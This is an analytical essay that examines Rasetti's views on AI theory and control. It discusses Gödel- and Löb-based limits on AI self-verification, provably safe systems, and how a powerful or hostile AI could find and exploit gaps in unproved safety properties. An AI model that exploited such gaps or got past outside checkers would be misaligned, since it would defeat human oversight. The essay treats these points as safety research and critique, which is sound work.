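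In *Rovescio vincente*, an article in the October 2025 issue of *Asimmetrie*, the physicist Matteo Osella prefers the analogy of the steam engine, which engineers were using before physicists had fully developed thermodynamics. The theory then explained the engines and helped make them more efficient. It also supplied a no-go theorem, by which an engine that takes in heat at 177°C and gives it off at 27°C can turn at most a third of that heat into work, whatever its design. Rasetti would like AI to have laws of this kind.

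The same histories weaken his sharp distinction between a practice and a science. Georg Ohm published his law in 1827, and it let people calculate currents decades before Maxwell. Poggio told Brain Inspired that a theory of AI will almost certainly not be four equations like Maxwell's. He hopes for principles like those of molecular biology, where the double helix explains how living things copy information. He also allows that LLMs or their successors might develop the theory instead of people, and that people might not understand it.

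In *Unifying complexity science and machine learning*, David Krakauer (2023) contrasts complexity science, which uses coarse descriptions for understanding, with machine learning, which uses fine detail for prediction. To unify them, Krakauer looks for simplicity in the process that generates a model rather than in the model itself. A trained network may have billions of parameters, but the rule for adjusting them takes only a few lines. Krakauer also regards broken ergodicity as typical of adaptive systems, whereas Rasetti thinks LLMs need enough noise to get around it.

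### What theory explains by 2026

Physicists have had a detailed theory of one kind of neural network since the 1980s. Elena Agliari and Adriano Barra recount in *Cogito ergo \sum* that John Hopfield proposed a network in 1982 that recalls a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Each unit is +1 or −1. The network stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) by setting the connection between any two units to the product of their values. If the first unit is flipped to −1, the values of the other three, each multiplied by its connection to the first, add up to 3. Because this total is positive, the first unit switches back to +1. Between 1985 and 1987 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the statistical mechanics of disordered magnets to analyse such networks. They found that a large network of N units can store about 0.14N random patterns before its recall collapses.

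Modern networks are harder to explain. The VC dimension of a network usually grows at least in proportion to its number of parameters, so for a network with a million parameters and an allowed error of 10%, the PAC formula gives a figure of around ten million examples. Yet researchers successfully train networks of that size on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images. The formula is still correct, because it covers the worst possible source of data. Osella criticizes much of the existing mathematics because such worst-case results ignore the structure and regularities of real data.

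A true phase transition in learning occurs in the simplified "teacher-student" model, where one network labels random examples and another is trained to learn its rule. Theorists calculate the lowest possible error from the ratio of examples to parameters. If every parameter is +1 or −1, this error drops suddenly to zero at about 1.25 examples per parameter. This result doesn't require assuming that LLMs are ergodic. According to the workshop report, the model also has "hard" regimes, where the examples contain enough information but no known fast algorithm can extract it.

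*Report of the workshop "The Complexity of Artificial Learning"* also gives a better explanation than noise for why extra parameters help. Theorists have proved for some simplified models that extra parameters let gradient descent, the usual method of reducing the error step by step, succeed with fewer examples. The report also describes a 2019 experiment at Google in which researchers trained 10,000 image classifiers and tested 40 measures that might predict how well each classifier would do on new images. The most reliable measure was flatness, meaning that small changes to the parameters hardly raise the error. This result is a correlation and doesn't explain why training finds flat regions.

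Poggio's current work explains why networks need many layers. A function is "compositionally sparse" if it combines simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. To approximate a function of eight variables to within 0.1, a network may need on the order of 10⁸ units if the function is smooth but has no other special structure, because the network has to cover eight dimensions in steps of about 0.1. If the function instead combines the variables in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, it consists of seven functions of two variables, and about 7 × 10² = 700 units are enough. A deep network can copy this structure layer by layer.

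Poggio told Brain Inspired that every function a computer can calculate in a reasonable time provably has such a structure. If so, compact deep networks exist for a huge range of tasks. The result doesn't guarantee that training will find these networks, and Rasetti most wants that step explained.

For LLMs, the most useful law is still an empirical one. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the error on new text to the formula

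error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and the other letters are constants. Both exponents came out at about 0.3, so ten times as much text roughly halves the last term. Engineers can use this to plan a training run before paying for it. It resembles Ohm's law more than Maxwell's equations, since it comes from measurement and doesn't explain the exponents. It also predicts average error, and says little about which particular questions a model will get wrong.

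### Mathematics "beyond Turing"

Rasetti wants a theory that covers more than training. In the brief, he writes that general AI would need new rules of computation that go "beyond Turing", and that the path there is most likely a dead end. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed list of rules, and with enough time it can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can. Rasetti told Start Magazine that neuroscientists now widely believe the brain performs operations that no Turing machine could simulate. Poggio, by contrast, says most people believe a machine could reproduce everything the brain does, though he is not completely convinced himself.

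One of Rasetti's reasons is that people reach a memory by many routes, while a computer looks it up at a single address. But Hopfield's network, which runs on an ordinary computer, also recalls a pattern from any sufficiently large part of it. Rasetti also suggests "Gandy?" as a way past Turing, without explaining the name. If he means Robin Gandy, Turing's student, Gandy's work counts against the suggestion. In 1980 Gandy argued that any deterministic machine made of discrete parts, with a lower limit on their size and an upper limit on the speed of signals between them, can calculate only what a Turing machine can.

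Poggio has a more modest doubt about efficiency. A computer can simulate the weather, but small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise. Poggio thinks consciousness might be out of reach in a similar way. This would be a serious practical barrier, but it would not require a new definition of computation.

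Whether or not brains can compute more than a Turing machine, an LLM can't, because it runs on an ordinary computer. A theory of its training doesn't need to go beyond Turing computation either. Mathematicians used ordinary mathematics to prove the limits of algorithms, and they can use the same mathematics to study the particular networks that engineers build.

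## How he connects missing theory to trust and control

Rasetti treats the missing theory as an ethical problem as well as a scientific one. After describing the black box in the 2026 brief, he calls AI "very fragile" and observes, somewhat surprised, that most of its weaknesses are ethical. He lists five weaknesses: people can't always understand its decisions, the decisions are often imprecise or discriminatory, control is weak, it uses a lot of energy, and the brain can do many things that it can't. He adds that causality, learnability, foresight and truthfulness all "converge on Ethics", because nobody can promote ethics without them.

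The weak control Rasetti describes is poor oversight of data collection and poor protection of users, not a machine escaping its makers. His link between opacity and ethics is easy to accept, because a bank that doesn't know why its program rejected someone can't know whether the reason was lawful. It is harder to see limited scope as an ethical failing, since even a pocket calculator has limited scope.

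A better theory would help with bias only up to a point. Suppose a bank's program correctly flags 80% of the applicants who would default and mistakenly flags 20% of those who would repay. In a group of 100 where 50 would default, it flags 40 defaulters and 10 others, so 80% of its flags are right. In a group of 100 where 20 would default, it flags 16 defaulters and 16 others, so only half its flags are right. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved versions of a general result that when groups default at different rates, no useful program that makes both kinds of mistake can have the same error rates and equally reliable flags across groups. Rasetti wants no-go theorems of this sort, but people still have to decide which kind of fairness to give up.

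### What changed after 2019

Rasetti was calmer in 2019, when he wrote his *Asimmetrie* essay. He already expected the most severe ethical constraints people had ever faced, and he warned that digital disinformation was making opinions and feelings easier to manipulate. But he saw no sign that people would struggle to keep AI in check if it misbehaved, because he thought aggressive, Machiavellian robots with ambitions of power were a long way off. His confidence is odd, given that he predicted earlier in the essay that artificial intelligences would reproduce, compete and evolve in ways too complex to forecast.

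He sounds more worried in his later remarks. In May 2025, Class Editori reported him saying that people must teach machines to tell good from evil, which is hard because machines lack common sense. In an interview with Start Magazine (2025), he called the ethical problem the most serious there is, but also complained that the European Union can't be a good referee if it has never kicked a ball. At a conference on 27 May 2026, according to Class Editori, he regretted that scientists had lacked the strength to limit the possible harmful effects of research, such as AI's effects on society and knowledge. He also warned that knowledge and the data AI relies on are now in private hands.

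Most of these complaints are about people. The 2019 essay ends with advice to worry about humans, not machines, and in the brief he writes that he fears human beings "far more" than any super-intelligent machine. If he is right, explaining the black box would solve only part of the problem, because a company can misuse a system it fully understands.

He also doubts that a superintelligence will make human intuition irrelevant. He argues that people have emotions and can "promote the improbable" and change paradigms. He expects AI to help bring about a successor species, *Homo sapiens-sapiens-sapiens*, that will stay ahead of its machines. He told Start Magazine that humanity is becoming a kind of neural network, with people as the neurons and mobile phones as the synapses, and that it will prevail over AI partly thanks to AI. These arguments have little bearing on control, because software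 can do serious harm without emotions or the ability to change paradigms, as when a computer virus shuts down a hospital.

### AI as a controller for an unstable world

Rasetti thinks the world can't be managed without AI, so he doesn't propose holding it back. In the brief he describes the planet as a "hyperbolic" system in which every equilibrium is unstable, like the balance of a tightrope walker. Such a system needs extremely fast and powerful control, which he believes only AI can supply. He uses "hyperbolic" loosely. In mathematics, small deviations from a hyperbolic equilibrium grow or shrink exponentially, and the equilibrium is stable if they all shrink. He mentions computer simulations of the planet but gives no details.

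His point about speed is sound. Let x be a deviation from balance, u the controller's correction and t the time in days:

dx/dt = x + u

Without correction, a deviation of 1 grows to about 20 in three days. If the controller sets u = −2x, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x and the deviation dies away. But if a day or more passes between measuring x and correcting it, no correction proportional to x will restore the balance.

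The controller must also respond correctly. If its response has the wrong sign, u = +2x, the deviation grows three times as fast as with no controller. Rasetti accepts that AI will sometimes make mistakes, and he quotes Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent. Yet he also writes that the slightest perturbation can lead to disaster. These views are consistent only if something catches the controller's mistakes before they grow.

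### A system that checks its own reasoning

Rasetti argues that an AI can't do this checking for itself. A system that repeatedly improves its own program has to judge whether its reasoning is reliable before it adopts a change, and it has only that reasoning to judge with. If it relies on its reasoning, a flaw there may prevent its own detection, but if it doubts its reasoning, it has no justification for its next step. Assurance must therefore come from an outside checker, which is finite and has limits of its own. Rasetti must have made a slip in giving human carelessness as an example of such an outside system, which he does in both the Italian and the English text.

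He says this has the same logical structure as Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem concerns a theory T that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Kurt Gödel showed how to code proofs as numbers, so that "T is consistent" becomes the statement that no number codes a proof in T that 0 = 1. This statement is called Con(T), and if T is consistent, T can't prove it.

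The proof uses a sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to "T has no proof of G". If T proved G, that proof could be checked within T, so T would also prove "T has a proof of G", which contradicts G. A consistent T therefore doesn't prove G. This argument can be written out inside T, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which a consistent T can't do.

Rasetti's argument resembles the theorem but doesn't follow from it. A trained network isn't a list of axioms, and a large language model can contradict itself from one answer to the next. The theorem also doesn't stop a system from proving many useful things about its own program. If the last line of a medical program replaces any dose above 10 with 10, the program can prove, without first proving its own consistency, that it never recommends more than 10.

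His dilemma does not depend on Gödel's theorem. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust the theory, even if Gödel had been wrong.

Löb's theorem of 1955 is a closer match to Rasetti's worry. If a formal system T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to an agent that acts only on what it can prove safe and wants to hand over to a successor with the same axioms. To approve the successor without checking each of its future steps, the agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can't do so in general unless its axioms are inconsistent. The handover works if the agent gives its successor weaker axioms, but the axioms then get weaker with each generation. This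 is a rigorous version of Rasetti's worry, though it applies only to agents that require formal proof, and current networks don't.

The limits of the outside checker are less serious than he implies, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro base a safety proposal on this difference in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They would let an AI write a program and the proof that it is safe, but not the checker. They point to an existing checker that can verify any proof from the ZFC axioms in 300 lines of code. It can't show that ZFC is consistent, but a person can read all of its code in an afternoon, which is impossible with a model's billions of parameters.

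### From a missing proof to a way in

Rasetti also offers proof as a remedy. He told Start Magazine that mathematics can help against falsehood because nobody can prove that a false thing is true. This holds only if the premises are true. For example, "everyone under 25 defaults" and "Anna is 24" validly imply that Anna will default, but the first premise is false, so the conclusion may be false too.

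In the brief, Rasetti calls proof the most powerful weapon against a superintelligence that governs the world without people, although he thinks such a thing will probably never exist. His argument starts from a different result of Gödel's, the completeness theorem. By this theorem, in first-order logic, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every model of them, meaning every mathematical structure in which the axioms all hold. Rasetti infers that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to break it, and a sufficiently powerful general AI will surely find it. He concludes that the AI's discovery will be exploited if the AI is hostile or somebody malicious controls it.

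Rasetti doesn't name Tegmark and Omohundro, but the passage follows theirs almost sentence by sentence, including the warning not to confuse the two Gödel theorems. His two changes are to say that a powerful AI surely will find the flaw, where they wrote that it "may well", and to drop their premise that even the largest computers have only finitely many states.

The theorem is weaker than he needs. If a property has no proof, some model of the axioms violates it, but that model may not be the real machine. For example, an engineer might describe a lift but forget to mention the lock that keeps its doors shut between floors. In some models of that description the doors open between floors, so the engineer can't prove that they stay shut. The real doors are safe, and the missing proof only shows that the description is incomplete.

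Arithmetic is a harder case because adding a forgotten detail doesn't solve it. A program with unlimited memory could work through every possible proof from the usual axioms of arithmetic and sound an alarm if it found a proof that 0 = 1. The safety property is that the alarm never sounds, which is equivalent to arithmetic being consistent. If arithmetic is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem implies that its axioms can't prove this property, and by Rasetti's inference there must be a way to set off the alarm.

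The property can't be proved from these axioms, but no intelligence of any kind could violate it. The completeness theorem gives a model in which the property fails, and that model contains a "number" coding a proof that 0 = 1. This number can't be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because for each of these we can prove from the axioms, by calculation, that it codes no such proof. It has to be a non-standard number, larger than all the ordinary ones. No machine could print the proof it supposedly codes, because anything a machine prints has a finite length and so an ordinary code number.

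A stronger theory such as ZFC proves that arithmetic is consistent, so "has no proof" always means "has no proof from these axioms". If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

Rasetti's inference would have held if he had included the premise he left out. If a machine has finitely many states and its designers know exactly how it moves between them, they can in principle list every state it can reach from the first one. If a dangerous state is on the list, the route to it is a real way to break the system; otherwise, the complete list proves that the system is safe. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so a proof may exist that is too long for anyone ever to write down.

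The last step of the argument, that an AI will find a flaw because one exists, fails even for finite machines. A lock with a 256-bit digital key has a key that opens it, but a machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need around 10⁵¹ years to try them all. An attacker might know a better method than guessing, and nobody has proved that no such method exists for the ciphers in everyday use. That is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't make the attacker certain to succeed.

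### What a proof would have to cover

Rasetti's brief has no plan for getting from a black box to a proof, but Tegmark and Omohundro have one. They expect that the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would extract these and rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof attached. Secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof. A machine that makes DNA, for example, would not start until it had checked a proof that the order was safe.

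People would still write the specification, with AI assistance. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and they suggest starting with simpler ones, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. This is a serious difficulty for Rasetti, because nobody can prove that a program satisfies a requirement that hasn't been formally stated. He wants machines that can tell good from evil in a form everyone could share, but he also says that science has no rigorous definition of truth or intelligence.

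*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, argues that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and suspects that any provably safe design would need an infeasible amount of computing. The paper's blanket claim is too strong, since engineers have proved important properties of seL4, the core of a working operating system, though Tegmark and Omohundro say it took a "gargantuan effort". Goertzel's point about physics is harder to answer, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list the gap between a mathematical model and a physical device as an open problem.

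Rasetti ends the brief by claiming that no AI, however intelligent, will ever do what is demonstrably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro say the same. It is true, but it offers protection only against actions that somebody has proved impossible, and only while the assumptions of the proof hold.

A flaw in Wi-Fi security illustrates the first condition. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected network keeps the device's encryption key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make the device install the same key again, which resets a counter and can expose messages. The key stayed secret, as proved, but the proof had not covered reinstalling it.

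The second condition can fail in the hardware. Proofs about software normally assume that memory keeps whatever a program writes to it. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a common type of memory chip could flip bits in the rows next to it. An attacker can do this to a verified program without contradicting the proof, because the proof assumed a chip that behaves differently.

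### The refutation of October 2026

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had widely used but never proved. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every method needs a number of steps that grows like cⁿ in the worst case, for some fixed c above 1. According to Aaronson (2026), the model's algorithm runs in time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which eventually falls below cⁿ for every such c.

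This supports part of what Rasetti, Tegmark and Omohundro fear. Experts had relied on an unproved assumption for years, and a capable AI found that it was false. But this doesn't show that an assumption can be broken just because it is unproved. The hypothesis was false all along, while arithmetic, as far as anyone knows, is consistent. The discovery also didn't make large puzzles easy. By that rough formula, n would have to reach about 10⁴³ before the √log n term cut the exponent by a factor of ten.

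It is also an awkward case for Rasetti's view of creativity. He writes in the brief that GPT's choices simply maximise the probability of certain behaviours, while human genius breaks paradigms. Here an AI overturned an assumption that human specialists had used as the basis for a large body of theory.

The refutation also shows that AI can supply proofs as well as find flaws, because refuting the hypothesis requires both a faster algorithm and a proof that it always finishes within the stated time. Tegmark and Omohundro were still hoping that AI would learn to find difficult proofs when they published their proposal in 2023. If an AI writes its proof in a formal language, a separate checker can verify every step, so people don't have to trust the AI's reasoning. But 3-SAT has an exact mathematical definition. For a power station or a hospital, people would still have to write the safety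 requirement and make sure that their description matches the building.
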